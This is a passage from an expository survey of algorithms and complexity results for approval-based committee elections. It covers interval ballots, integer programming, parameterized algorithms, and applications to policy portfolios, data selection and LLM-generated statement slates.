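A single dissenter can have great influence under minimax. *Multiple Referenda and Multiwinner Elections Using Hamming Distances* (Amanatidis, Barrot and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which 20 voters want the same two of four items and one voter wants the other two. With two seats, minimax picks one item from each pair, which puts every voter at Hamming distance 2 from the committee.

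To soften this, they sort the agents' distances from largest to smallest and apply an ordered weighted average (OWA), so that worse-off agents count more without deciding everything. Equal weights give Approval Voting, and the weights 1, 0, …, 0 give minimax. For a committee of fixed size, minimizing the average distance over everyone except the best-off agent is already NP-hard. With n agents, however, Approval Voting achieves an average at most n/(n − 1) times the best possible, which is at most about 0.1 percent above it for 1,000 agents. For all weights that never increase from the worst-off agent to the best-off, Approval Voting stays within a factor of 3 of the best possible.

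Ignoring the worst-off agent instead is computationally easy. An algorithm can leave out each agent in turn, run Approval Voting on the rest, and keep the committee with the lowest total distance. Leaving out any fixed number of agents also takes polynomial time, since the algorithm can try every group of that size. Elkind and Ismaili suggest using weights that ignore the worst-off agents when ordering snacks for a conference, where the organizers can make separate arrangements for a few picky eaters.

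## Voters who can be placed on a line

The hardness proofs for Thiele rules rely on ballots that overlap in complicated ways. If the agents or the items fit on a line, the overlaps are much simpler, and a fast algorithm can find the exact best committee under every Thiele rule, including PAV and CC. This has been known since 2016 for items on a line, but the case of agents on a line remained open until two different proofs appeared in the spring of 2026.

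### Two ways to use a line

Suppose a district wants to open k clinics along its main road, and each resident approves the sites close enough to home. Every ballot then contains consecutive sites. An election is *candidate-interval* if one can order the candidates so that each voter approves a consecutive run of them. An election among politicians on a left-right scale is another example, if each voter approves everyone within some distance of their own position.

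Suppose a radio station is choosing k programmes, and each programme appeals to listeners in a certain age range. If the listeners are ordered by age, each programme's supporters are consecutive, so the election is *voter-interval*. A listener's own ballot may show no obvious pattern, because the news, a comedy and a football show may have nothing in common except that people aged 40 like all three. Lassota and Sornat mention income and education as other possible orders.

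*Structure in Dichotomous Preferences* (Elkind and Lackner, 2015) introduced the definitions of candidate-interval and voter-interval elections. It shows that an election is candidate-interval exactly when agents and items can be placed on a line so that each agent approves everything within its own reach. *An Analysis of Approval-Based Committee Rules for 2D-Euclidean Elections* (Godziszewski, Batko and colleagues, 2021) shows that in voter-interval elections the items have reaches instead, and compares an item's reach to a candidate's charisma. If all the reaches are equal, the election has both properties. A fast algorithm can find a suitable order whenever one exists, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains.

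Elkind and Lackner conjectured that PAV remains NP-hard on both kinds of election. Both conjectures turned out to be wrong, unless P equals NP.

### Items on a line

*Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity* (Peters, 2016) refuted the conjecture for candidate-interval elections using the linear relaxation of PAV's integer program, which allows fractional committees. The best fractional committee can score more than any real one, as in the earlier example with two seats and six agents who approve the six pairs from a, b, c and d. But if the items lie on a line in that order, the only pairs an agent can approve are {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}. With one agent for each of these pairs, the fractional committee with half of every item scores 3, while the real committee {b, c} scores 3.5.

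On candidate-interval ballots, a fractional committee can always be turned into a real one without lowering the score. The proof uses a running count of the shares along the line. With half of every item, the counts after a, b, c and d are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. An agent's total share is the count at the end of its stretch minus the count just before the start.

All the counts with the same fractional part, here 0.5 and 1.5, can be moved up or down together. An agent's total stays the same if both of its counts move or neither does. Any other agent has a total between two whole numbers, where its score changes at a constant rate. The committee's score therefore changes at a constant rate too, so at least one of the two directions doesn't lower it. The counts move in that direction until they become whole or reach the same fractional part as some others. Each such move reduces the number of different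 fractional parts, so eventually all the counts are whole. The last count is the committee size, so it is whole from the start and never moves. In the example, raising 0.5 and 1.5 by a half gives the counts 1, 1, 2 and 2, which is the committee {a, c} with 3 points.

Peters's own proof uses determinants. A linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of the region that its constraints allow. At a corner, enough constraints hold with equality to determine every variable, and solving these equations means dividing whole numbers by the determinant of their coefficients. A matrix is *totally unimodular* if every square matrix formed by keeping some of its rows and the same number of its columns has determinant −1, 0 or 1. If the constraint matrix has this property, the division is by 1 or −1, so every corner is a whole-number solution.

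A matrix of zeros and ones is totally unimodular if the ones in each row are consecutive. Candidate-interval ballots have this form once the candidates are in order. The constraint on committee size adds a row of all ones, so the matrix remains totally unimodular.

An organizer doesn't need to know the order, or even whether one exists. Standard solvers for integer programs start with the linear relaxation, which already gives an exact answer on candidate-interval ballots, so they can stop there. The same program is still correct on other ballots but may take much longer to solve. In 2020, Peters and Lackner extended the result to items on a circle, such as the hours of the day.

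### Why agents on a line were harder

Suppose three listeners of different ages each approve the news, a, and one programme made for their own age group, b, c or d. This election is voter-interval. It isn't candidate-interval, because a would need to be next to all three other items. The table shows the ballots, with the row for the committee size at the bottom.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
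| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Committee size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Subtracting the three agents' rows from the last row leaves −2, 0, 0, 0, so the determinant has absolute value 2. The matrix is therefore not totally unimodular, and solutions can be fractional. With two seats and a total share of 1 for each agent, the same subtraction gives −2a = −1, and the only solution selects half of every item.

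Under CC, this fractional committee scores 3, as much as any real committee, so a solver may return it. Under PAV, it scores 3, less than the 3.5 that {a, b} scores. Lassota and Sornat extend the example to larger elections. With 99 agents and 100 items, the determinant is −98.

The example shows that Peters's proof doesn't carry over, but not that the problem is hard. Fast algorithms for voter-interval ballots were already known for CC and for rules that count only a fixed number of items per agent, but not for PAV.

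### Charging a price for each item

Manurangsi and Sornat (2026), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Thiele Voting Rules with Voter Interval Preferences*, remove the matrix row that fixes the number of seats. They instead subtract the same penalty from the score for each chosen item and look for the highest-scoring committee of any size. Without that row, the ones in each column of a voter-interval matrix are consecutive, so the matrix is totally unimodular and the linear program selects whole items. A higher penalty leads to a smaller committee, so the algorithm can find the right penalty by binary search.

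In the example with ten agents and seven items, the best PAV scores for one to four seats are 6, 9, 12 and 14. With a penalty of 2.5 points per item, the best choice is a, b and d, because any further item would add at most 2 points. No penalty guarantees a committee of two. At a penalty of 3, the best committees of one, two and three items all score 3 points after the penalty, so the solver may return any of them. A higher penalty makes one item better than two, and a lower penalty makes three better than two.

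In other elections, no per-seat penalty works. Suppose six agents form three pairs. Each pair approves an item of its own, and one agent from each pair also approves the same fourth item. The best CC scores for one, two and three seats are 3, 4 and 6, so the third seat adds more than the second. For a committee of two to come out best, the penalty would have to be at most 1, since otherwise a single item would be better, and at least 2, since otherwise three items would be better.

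Manurangsi and Sornat prove that this never happens on voter-interval ballots. The best score is *concave* in the number of seats, meaning that each additional seat adds no more than the one before. To prove this, they take a smaller and a larger committee and construct one halfway between them in size whose score is at least the average of their scores.

Suppose six agents are numbered by age. The smaller committee has one item, which all six approve. The larger has three items, the first approved by agents 1 and 2, the second by agents 3 and 4, and the third by agents 5 and 6.

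1. List the four items as stretches of agents: 1–6, 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. Sort the starting points and the end points separately, then pair them up in order. This gives 1–2, 1–4, 3–6 and 5–6, and each agent is still in the same number of stretches as before.
2. Deal these stretches alternately into two halves, 1–2 with 3–6 and 1–4 with 5–6. The stretches that contain a given agent are consecutive in the list, so that agent's numbers in the two halves differ by at most one. Because the weights never increase, an even split gives each agent the highest combined score. One of the halves therefore scores at least the average of the two original committees, which is 6 here.
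3. Turn the new stretches back into real items. Here 1–4 and 3–6 came from swapping the ends of 1–6 and 3–4. A half that contains only one of the swapped stretches gets the longer real item, which has at least the same supporters. The half with 1–2 and 3–6 becomes the committee with 1–2 and 1–6.

This committee scores 7 points under PAV. Any items the two committees share stay in place, and the procedure applies to the rest. Repeating it can produce a committee of any size between the two. When the price search finds only a committee that is too small and one that is too large, the algorithm combines them in this way, and concavity guarantees that the result is optimal.

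### What Gemini contributed

Manurangsi and Sornat published their exchanges with Google's Gemini models. They first asked Gemini Pro to prove that the problem was NP-hard. It correctly answered that the problem could be solved in polynomial time, but its algorithm was wrong because it could choose more than k items. When they pointed this out, the model proposed adding a penalty for each chosen item, which is essentially the method they used.

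However, Gemini Pro's proofs of concavity failed. One assumed that a voter-interval matrix with a row of ones added is always totally unimodular, and the researchers gave the matrix from the radio example, with its columns reordered, as a counterexample. The next attempt again used a kind of argument that they had already rejected.

They then restated the missing step as a problem about intervals, with no mention of voting, and gave it to Gemini Deep Think. Its first response was a correct proof using the three steps above. The researchers checked the proof, extended it from committees whose sizes differ by two to committees of any two sizes, and turned it into a polynomial-time procedure. They also dealt with items in both committees, which the model's version could have chosen twice.

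Both main ideas therefore came from the models. But the researchers had to recognize the wrong proofs, and the correct one came only after they isolated the exact statement to prove.

### Moving shares to better-supported items

Avramidis, Lassota and colleagues solved the problem independently and without prices in *Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations* (2026). They showed that on voter-interval ballots, the original relaxation always has an optimal solution made of whole items, even though some of its corners are fractional.

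The algorithm starts from any optimal fractional committee. One item *dominates* another if it has all of the other's supporters and at least one more. Whenever one item dominates another, the algorithm moves share from the dominated item to the dominating one until the dominated item's share is 0 or the dominating item's share is 1. No agent's total falls, so the score doesn't fall either.

In the radio example, the news dominates the other three programmes. Starting from half of each, the algorithm moves b's half to a, which leaves all of a and half each of c and d. Neither c nor d dominates the other, so no further move is possible.

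A result in *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (2025) implies that the items that still have fractional shares always form a candidate-interval election. If none of them dominates another, ordering them by their first supporter also orders them by their last. An agent approves the items whose first supporter is at or before its own position and whose last supporter is at or after it, so the items it approves are consecutive in this order. Peters's method can then fill the remaining seats, with each agent's weights continuing from where the items already chosen left off. In the example, it picks c or d. The re-pairing step in Manurangsi and Sornat's proof relies on the same fact, since it creates a list of stretches whose starting points and end points are in the same order.

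For PAV, the moves are never necessary. Avramidis and colleagues prove that if all the weights are positive and strictly decreasing, every optimal corner consists of whole items. With voter-interval ballots, as with candidate-interval ballots, an organizer can therefore run the standard program for PAV and get an optimal committee from any solver that returns a corner. For CC, whose later weights are zero, the solution may still need the moves.

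Avramidis and colleagues describe their method as simpler than the price search. It also seems more useful in practice because it keeps the standard program, and it works for more elections. But concavity is useful in its own right to an organizer considering a larger committee, because it means that no later seat will add more than the next one.

### Where a line stops being enough

Suppose visitors to a one-day festival stay for different periods, and each visitor approves every concert they can hear any part of. The visitors (agents) and concerts (items) are both intervals of time, and an agent approves an item if the two overlap. This class contains all candidate-interval and voter-interval elections, and some that are neither. Godziszewski and colleagues found a fast algorithm for CC on this class but left PAV open. The method of moving shares solves the problem on this class for every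 Thiele rule, including PAV.

If visitors instead approve only the concerts they can hear in full, a concert's stretch has to lie inside the visitor's. Avramidis and colleagues show that elections of this kind are exactly the *linearly consistent* ones, which *Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains* (2021) had defined more abstractly. They also prove that this class is strictly larger than the one based on overlaps, and their algorithm works for it too.

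The problem becomes hard again when a tree replaces the line. Each agent and each item now occupies a connected part of the tree, and an agent approves the items whose parts overlap its own. If the tree is a star with one item at the end of each branch, an agent's part can consist of the centre and any selection of branches. Every possible set of ballots therefore fits, and finding the best committee is as hard as it is in general. Limiting the tree to three-way junctions wouldn't help, because every agent's part could include all the junctions.

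The problem also becomes NP-hard again with a second dimension, as mentioned earlier for PAV and CC. Godziszewski and colleagues prove this for every Thiele rule except AV, even if all agents approve items within the same distance and the algorithm knows all the positions. Their proof uses equal coins lying flat on a table, some of them touching. For PAV and CC, each coin's centre is an item, and an agent at each point where two coins touch approves both items. The rest works like the earlier proof from Independent Set, with three supporters for every item. A committee of r items scores 3r only if no two of its coins touch, and deciding whether such a committee exists is NP-hard.

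The best committee may be easy to find if voters judge politicians only on economic policy, but this is no longer guaranteed if they also care about social policy, because describing their views then takes two dimensions instead of one.

### Rankings on a line

Rankings have a similar structure when people vote on a quantity such as a tax rate. They are *single-peaked* if the items can be put in one order, shared by all agents, so that each agent likes items less as they get further from its favourite in either direction. For example, someone whose favourite rate is 30 percent prefers 20 to 10 and 40 to 50, but may rank 20 and 40 either way.

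Betzler and colleagues had already found a fast algorithm for CC on such rankings. They also found one for choosing the committee that is best for the worst-off agent, a problem that is hard even to approximate for rankings in general. But Monroe's rule, a relative of CC that gives every committee member an equal number of agents to represent, can remain NP-hard.

Peters extended the fast algorithms to all weights that never increase. One way to see why this works is to replace each agent with several who cast approval ballots. The first approves only the original agent's top item, the next its top two, and so on up to its top m − 1. An item's Borda utility is the number of these ballots that contain it, and for any such weights, the new agents' scores for a committee add up to the original agent's score. If the rankings are single-peaked, each new ballot is an unbroken stretch of the line.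 A hundred agents who rank 20 items thus become 1,900 agents in a candidate-interval election.

Choosing a committee becomes tractable on a line even when agents are cautious and judge a committee by its worst item. An agent's least-liked committee member is always the leftmost or rightmost one, so an algorithm can try every pair of items as the two ends of the committee and fill the remaining seats with any items between them.

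Rankings are *single-crossing* if the agents can be ordered so that, for any two items, everyone who prefers the first is on one side of some point and everyone who prefers the second is on the other. For example, if richer voters prefer lower taxes, those who prefer the lower of two rates are all at the richer end. Lassota and Sornat report that, once the order is known, CC has algorithms for both kinds of ranking that take little longer than reading the ballots.

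### Ballots that almost fit

*Pareto Optimality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) argues that interval ballots may be more realistic than arbitrary ones, because most people tend to approve similar options. This tendency is plausible, but the theorems require every ballot to fit. Three voters like the radio listeners, who share one approved item and each approve another that the other two don't, rule out a candidate-interval order. Three such people will almost certainly exist among thousands of real voters, so large elections probably rarely have ballots that all fit.

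An organizer loses little by trying the standard program anyway, because exact solving was quick on the participatory budgeting elections described earlier, where ballots did not have to fit on a line.

Guarantees are also possible for elections that are nearly candidate-interval. *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2026) notes that often only a few items keep an election from being candidate-interval, and gives an algorithm for meeting a fairness condition in such elections. The same approach works for Thiele rules. If an election would be candidate-interval without ten known items, one can try all 1,024 ways of choosing or rejecting them. Each time, the other items form a candidate-interval election for the remaining seats, in which some agents have already used up their first weights. One linear program solves each of these elections.

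If only a few agents don't fit the line, one can leave them out, solve the problem exactly for the rest and bound the loss. With ten seats, no agent adds more than 2.93 points to a PAV score, so leaving out ten of 1,000 agents lowers the score by at most 29.3 points. If the best score is 1,500, that is less than 2 percent. But the agents left out may be a minority who share unusual views. With 100 seats, ten such agents are enough to be entitled to a seat under justified representation, and this method would ignore them.

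A known order can also shorten the questionnaire. *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (2025) describes a method that finds one item an agent approves, then locates the two ends of the agent's approved stretch by repeated halving. With 1,000 items, finding each end takes about ten questions. In the paper's model, the average number of questions per agent grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. The method saves questions by skipping most items, so if an agent likes something outside its stretch or dislikes something inside it, the method is likely to record the wrong ballot without anyone noticing.

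## Few voters, many voters, and agents with several objectives

Ballots that fit on a line are easy to handle however many there are. Without such structure, fast exact algorithms need some quantity in the election to be small, and it matters which one. The table shows the complexity of exact PAV and CC when the quantity in the left column is small and everything else may be large.

| Small quantity | Finding the best committee |
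|---|---|
| Items | fast, by trying every set of items |
| Agents | fixed-parameter tractable |
| Seats | polynomial for any fixed number, but the exponent grows with it |
| Supporters per item, if at most two | polynomial |
| Supporters per item, if three are allowed | NP-hard, even with two approvals per agent |
| Seats and supporters per item together | fixed-parameter tractable |
| Best possible score | fixed-parameter tractable |

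The third row assumes that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] differ. Algorithms that rely on a small number of agents seldom help in elections among people, but they can help a single decision maker with a handful of objectives.

### Objectives as voters

Suppose a city's planning software has to choose three transport projects from 5,000, and the city has five objectives: safety, clean air, short journeys, low fares and access for disabled people. Each objective is an agent whose approval ballot lists the projects that serve it. The weights set how much a second or third project serving the same objective is worth.

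If one project per objective is enough, the weights are 1, 0, 0. If each additional project helps as much as the first, they are 1, 1, 1. If each project fails with probability q, they are 1, q, q², as for the library's journals. The total score is then proportional to the expected number of objectives with at least one project that succeeds.

Suppose the useful projects fall into three groups. Projects in group X serve safety, clean air and short journeys, those in group Y serve short journeys and low fares, and those in group Z serve only access. Each group has at least three projects, and every project outside the groups serves only objectives from a single group's list.

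| Projects chosen | Weights 1, 0, 0 | Weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 | Weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | **5** | 5.5 | 6 |
| X, X, Y | 4 | **5.83** | 8 |
| X, X, X | 3 | 5.5 | **9** |

With the failure weights, the planner should take one project from each group if q is below about 41 percent. If q is between 41 and 71 percent, it should take two from X and one from Y, and if q is above 71 percent, it should take all three from X.

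Under the PAV weights, the access objective gets no seat. Proportionality allows this, because with five agents and three seats, a group needs at least two agents to claim a seat. That may be acceptable for some objectives. If access is a legal requirement, however, the planner should require every committee to meet it, because in any sum, gains on other objectives can outweigh it.

Comparing utilities between agents is hard to justify when the agents are people, but it is unavoidable here because whoever sets up the planner has to decide how much safety is worth in fares. Many of the algorithms below also work when each objective has its own value for an approved item, so safety can count three times as much as fares. Lassota and Sornat also let each agent have its own list of weights, so a backup project could add value for safety but not for fares.

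### Grouping options by what they serve

Two projects that serve the same objectives are interchangeable, so the planner only has to decide how many of each type to choose. Five objectives allow at most 2⁵ = 32 types, including projects that serve none of them. With ten seats instead of three, there are about 2.7 × 10³⁰ possible committees but only 1,121,099,408 ways to divide the seats among 32 types. A computer that scores a billion of these a second can find the exact optimum in just over a second, whatever the weights are.

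Lassota and Sornat shorten the list further with the dominance relation that also helps on voter-interval ballots. Replacing a dominated item with one that has all its supporters and more leaves every agent with at least as many approved items, so some optimal committee contains no item that an outside item dominates. The planner can therefore delete every project that at least k others dominate. In the transport example, only X, Y and Z remain, which leaves ten combinations to score.

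Enumeration soon becomes impractical as objectives are added. Ten objectives allow 1,024 types, and there are more than 10²³ ways to divide ten seats among them. An integer program scales better. It has one integer variable for each type, the number of items to take from that type. The variables add up to k, and none exceeds the number of items available of its type. An objective's count is the sum of the variables for the types that serve it.

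Algorithms for such programs, beginning with Lenstra's in 1983, take time that explodes only in the number of variables. Since there can be 2ⁿ variables for n agents, the known bound for Thiele rules is doubly exponential, about

2^(2^(c·n))

for some constant c, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the input. The problem is therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents, though the bound means little beyond a handful of them. A solver may still do well with more, because the number of types that actually occur is never larger than the number of items. With 5,000 projects there are at most 5,000 variables, even for a hundred objectives.

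Nobody knows whether the double exponential is necessary. *Near-Tight Algorithms* used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to derive a lower bound exponential in n. For PAV and CC, the reduction from graphs with three edges at every vertex gives a slightly weaker bound that needs only weak ETH. This weaker bound rules out any algorithm whose running time grows only like 2^(n^c) for a fixed c below 1.

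### Objectives that need more than one option

Some weights make the best committee nearly impossible to approximate in general but easy to find when there are few agents. One example is the weights 0, …, 0, 1, under which an objective counts only when every chosen option serves it. The planner can check, for each of the 32 groups of objectives, whether at least k options serve every objective in the group. Any k options that serve the largest such group form a best committee.

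*Parameterized Algorithms for Finding a Collective Set of Items* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2020) uses this method and extends the integer program to many other lists of weights that rise. On approval ballots, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents for the second-best weights 0, 1, 0, …, 0, for any list made up of a few non-increasing stretches, and for the weights 1, 2, 3, and so on.

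Bredereck and colleagues also consider negative weights. A professor may want one or two new doctoral students with shared interests, be indifferent to a third, and be increasingly overworked after that. This gives the weights 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, −1, so six such students are worse than none. An objective might have similar weights if every extra option needs supervision. They prove that if the weights can be any sequence of −1, 0 and 1, the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents unless FPT equals W[1]. They left open whether any non-negative weights are this hard on approval ballots. With five objectives and ten seats, enumerating the type counts still works for negative weights.

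### Options with scores instead of approvals

If the planner scores every project from 0 to 100 on each of five objectives, hardly any two projects get the same scores, so grouping identical projects saves almost no computation. One remedy is a coarser scale, such as "not at all", "partly" and "fully", which allows only 3⁵ = 243 types.

For arbitrary utilities and weights, Skowron and colleagues give an integer program with more detailed variables. The variable x_j is 1 if item j is on the committee, and x_{i,j,r} is 1 if item j takes position r among agent i's chosen items. The program is:

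- maximize the sum, over all agents i, items j and positions r, of αᵣ × (agent i's utility for item j) × x_{i,j,r}
- exactly k of the x_j are 1
- x_{i,j,r} can be 1 only if x_j is 1
- for each agent, every position holds exactly one item, and no item takes two positions

This is enough if the weights never increase, because the true order of the items then gives the highest score. For example, an agent that values its two items at 9 and 4 has a score of 2 × 9 + 4 = 22 under weights 2, 1. The wrong order would give 2 × 4 + 9 = 17, so a solver maximizing the score won't choose it.

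Under weights 1, 2, however, the true score is 9 + 2 × 4 = 17, and the solver could report 4 + 2 × 9 = 22 by putting the worse item first. The program needs an extra constraint for each agent and each pair of neighbouring positions, requiring the earlier item to be worth at least as much as the later one. Without these constraints, the solver might return a committee whose real score is far below the best.

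For 1,000 agents, 100 items and ten seats, this program has 1,000,100 variables, compared with 10,100 in the approval program. Sorting adds another 9,000 constraints.

Bredereck and colleagues use the same fact about order in an algorithm for few agents and few seats. It tries every combination of rankings the agents might give the k chosen places, before knowing which items fill them. Each combination fixes the value of every item in every place, so a standard matching algorithm can find the best assignment. A wrong combination can only lower the score, so the highest result is correct. With five objectives as the agents and three seats, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations. With ten seats there are about 6 × 10³², so the algorithm is useful only for very small committees.

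CC needs far fewer guesses because the best committee divides the objectives into groups that share a best option, and five objectives can be divided in only 52 ways. For each division into at most k groups, the planner gives each group the option with the highest total utility for it. Leftover seats don't affect this method, so it works as well for ten seats as for three. Betzler and colleagues had already shown that CC is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents for any utilities.

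If each agent instead counts only its second-best selected option (weights 0, 1, 0, …, 0), Bredereck and colleagues prove that the problem with Borda utilities is not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents unless FPT equals W[1], although it is tractable in this sense for approval ballots. For Borda utilities with PAV's weights, they found neither an exact fixed-parameter algorithm nor a proof that none exists.

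They do give an approximation scheme for both cases. It rounds each utility down to a coarser scale and replaces each agent with several who cast approval ballots, one for each step of the scale. The number of steps depends only on the number of agents and the accuracy required, so the new election still has few agents, and the method for approvals can solve it. Rounding introduces little error because under Borda utilities every agent gets a good score from many items.

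### Few seats, few supporters or a low score

A small committee helps less than a small number of agents, because the exponent in the running time still grows with the number of seats. The problem is easy, though, when there is only one seat. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), language-model agents approve any number of proposed solutions to a question. If such a group needs only one solution, every Thiele rule picks the one with the most approvals.

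The fast algorithm for items with at most two supporters suits planners whose options each serve at most two objectives, even when there are hundreds of objectives and the committee is large. It also allows a separate weight for each objective. It is not yet known whether a direct combinatorial method could replace the algorithm's integer program.

Lassota and Sornat's other algorithm is for elections in which the best score, d, is small. They scale the weights so that the first is 1, because otherwise dividing all the weights by a large number could make any score small without making the problem easier.

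If there are fewer agents than seats, a committee can give every agent an approved item, so n is at most d and the grouping method applies. If there are at least as many agents as seats, the greedy algorithm can serve at least k of them, so k is at most d. No item can have more than d supporters, since that item alone would score more than d. The best committee therefore has at most d² approvals in total.

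The algorithm looks for these approvals by *colour coding*. It gives each approval one of a limited number of colours, and the colour determines whether the approval counts as an agent's first, second or third. If the approvals of the best committee all get different and correct colours, finding that committee becomes a covering problem that can be solved quickly for small d. The algorithm tries enough colourings to guarantee that one of them is right.

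This algorithm answered an open question about PAV, but it is impractical. The bound on its running time contains 2 to a power of roughly d^d, where d is the score, and d^d is ten billion when the score is ten. Gupta and others independently found another algorithm for low scores, which colours the items and agents instead of the approvals.

### What solvers manage in practice

The number of agents affects a general-purpose solver less than these bounds suggest. The elections in *How to Sample Approval Elections?* had 1,000 agents, far too many for any guarantee based on types, but the solver Gurobi still took less than a second on the real elections and on several kinds of artificial election with 100 items.

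The solver tended to take longer on artificial elections with less structure, where ballots came closer to a coin toss for every item. Elections with two opposed camps of voters could also be difficult, as could those whose ballots were very noisy copies of a single ballot with many approvals. The real ballots contained few approvals, which the researchers expect of realistic elections in general.

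A planner can therefore add objectives without making the problem slow, as long as each option serves only a few of them or the objectives overlap in regular ways. With five objectives, speed is unlikely to be a problem either way, because grouping leaves the solver with at most 32 whole numbers to choose.

### Committees of policies

Reinforcement learning trains a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, by rewarding good results. A robot with many different tasks can keep several policies and use the best one for each task. This is CC with tasks as agents and policies as items. Ge, Lanier and colleagues (2025) call such a set of policies a policy committee in *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks*.

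Their method, PACMAN, describes each task by a list of numbers. It chooses K points so that as many sampled tasks as possible lie within a fixed distance of a chosen point in every coordinate, and then trains one policy for each point. Choosing the points before training limits the number of resource-intensive training runs to K.

In one of the paper's examples, a machine has five tasks, which are to reach speeds of 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100. A policy succeeds at a task if it comes within 1 of the target speed. Two policies trained for speeds of 11 and 21 serve four of the five tasks. Ordinary clustering, which minimizes squared distances, would train one policy for 100 and the other for 16, the average of the remaining speeds, and so would serve only one task.

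PACMAN's simplest selection step allows only sampled tasks as points. This is the maximum coverage problem, so the greedy algorithm achieves at least 63.2 percent of the best coverage possible with those points. But even the best coverage may be poor. For example, none of the five speeds is within 1 of another, so any two of them serve only two tasks.

When each task is described by one number, this restriction loses at most half of the tasks served. With d numbers, it can reduce the number served by a factor of up to 2^d, because the box of tasks around a freely chosen point splits into 2^d smaller boxes, and a sampled task is sure to serve only the tasks in its own smaller box. Ge and colleagues prove that when d is unlimited, even the best placement of a single point is nearly impossible to approximate unless P equals NP. For fixed d, their second selection method guarantees a constant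 share by looking for points where the boxes around several tasks overlap. The small quantity here is therefore d, the length of a task's description, regardless of the number of tasks.

In simulated robot control, PACMAN did better than 11 other methods, often by a large margin. The greedy step worked well despite its weak guarantee, so these tasks were probably much easier to group than the worst case.

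### Few objectives but many users

Three objectives can also produce infinitely many agents, if every possible mixture of them counts as an agent. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) considers language models trained for several rewards, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. Users want different mixtures of these, and each mixture is a list of weights that add up to 1.

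Their algorithm, PALM, replaces the mixtures with a finite grid. It trains a model for one mixture at a time and skips any mixture that an existing model serves nearly as well as possible. An optional last step looks for the smallest set of these models that still serves every mixture on the grid. This is the *set cover* problem, a close relative of CC in which every agent must be served and the goal is to use as few seats as possible, rather than to serve as many agents as possible with a fixed number of seats. PALM can use a greedy algorithm for this step too.

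The proven limit on the number of models is exponential in the number of objectives. With d objectives and tolerances μ and α, it is

d × (2 + (6/μ) log(1/α))^(d − 1)

For μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, this allows 1,109 models for two objectives and about 920,000 for three. The loss is then guaranteed to be at most 10 percent plus a fixed error that depends on the size of the rewards.

In the experiments, PALM trained far fewer models than there were grid points, and its portfolios generally came closer to the best possible rewards than sets of the same size built from evenly spaced or random mixtures. A provider could offer its users such a portfolio without training a model for each of them. The five-objective planner's problem is easier because its city has already chosen one mixture.

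### Choosing training documents

When Fahrbach and colleagues treat documents as items and topics as agents, each topic counts up to c documents and ignores the rest.

A system might have to choose 10,000 documents from a million, each covering five of 2,000 topics. With topics as the agents, there are far too many for the grouping method, and few documents share exactly the same five. The committee and the best score are also large. Only the number of topics per document is small, but the fast exact algorithm requires it to be two or less. If only five broad topics mattered, the million documents would fall into at most 32 types, and the integer program would need no more than 32 whole-number variables, even for 10,000 seats.

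With 2,000 topics, approximation is the realistic option. The 10,000 chosen documents have 50,000 topic labels, enough for 25 documents on every topic. If c is the number of documents each topic needs, relaxing and rounding guarantees 63.2 percent of the best score for c = 1, 92 percent for c = 25, and at least 98.7 percent for c = 1,000. The greedy algorithm has a weaker guarantee but takes only about 50 billion steps, or 50 seconds at a billion steps a second.

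Using the limit c means assuming that the 25th document on a topic is as useful for learning as the first and that the 26th is useless. A gradual decline seems more plausible. Fahrbach and colleagues mention a machine-translation study by Kirchhoff and Bilmes in which valuing j examples at √j worked slightly better than using a logarithm. With square-root values, the first three documents on a topic add 1, 0.41 and 0.32, and the Poisson formula gives a guarantee of about 77 percent. One can test these weights by training models on the chosen data and comparing the results.

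Counting topics also doesn't account for how similar two documents are. Two copies of the same article both count towards the 25, so duplicates must be removed before the selection starts. Fahrbach and colleagues used documents only as an illustration and ran their experiments on networks, so their results don't show how much a few more percent of coverage would improve a trained model.

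## Slates of statements written by a language model

A computer can search a million documents, but not every text someone might write. With a vocabulary of a million words, there are up to 10³⁰⁰ texts of 50 words. This is a problem for an organizer who wants a few statements that together represent what a population thinks.

On Polis and Remesh, two online platforms for public consultation, participants write short comments and vote on other people's, and the platform picks out comments that represent the different views. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) treats this as a committee election with incomplete approval ballots. The ballots are incomplete because each participant evaluates only a small fraction of the comments, as *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains. But the statement that would best unite a fifth of the participants may be one that nobody wrote. In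 *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues therefore treat every possible statement as a candidate. They use a large language model to write statements and to predict who would agree with them, and they call the chosen committee a *slate*.

### Two kinds of query

The algorithm starts with no list of items and no table of utilities. It gets both from a language model, through two kinds of query:

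- A *discriminative query* takes one agent and one statement and returns the agent's utility for the statement.
- A *generative query* takes a group of agents and a number r. It returns the statement whose r-th highest utility within the group is as high as possible.

If the group has 40 agents and r is 20, the query searches for a statement that some 20 of them like as much as possible, ignoring the views of the other 20. If r is 40, it searches for a statement that all 40 like as much as possible, and if r is 1, it searches for one that suits a single agent perfectly.

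To represent 100 agents with five statements, the procedure repeats these steps five times:

1. Use a generative query to get the statement with the highest 20th-highest utility among the remaining agents.
2. Add it to the slate.
3. Use discriminative queries to find the 20 remaining agents who value it most, and remove them.

This resembles the greedy algorithm for CC, except that that algorithm stops counting everyone who approves the new item. Here each statement uses up only n/k agents (rounded up or down), so a group of 60 with similar views can get three statements.

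### Balanced justified representation

If the queries are perfect, the slate satisfies *balanced justified representation* (BJR). This means that the agents can be divided evenly among the statements so that no group of at least n/k agents has a justified complaint. A group has such a complaint if, for some number θ, its members all value the same possible statement at θ or more but each values their assigned statement at less than θ.

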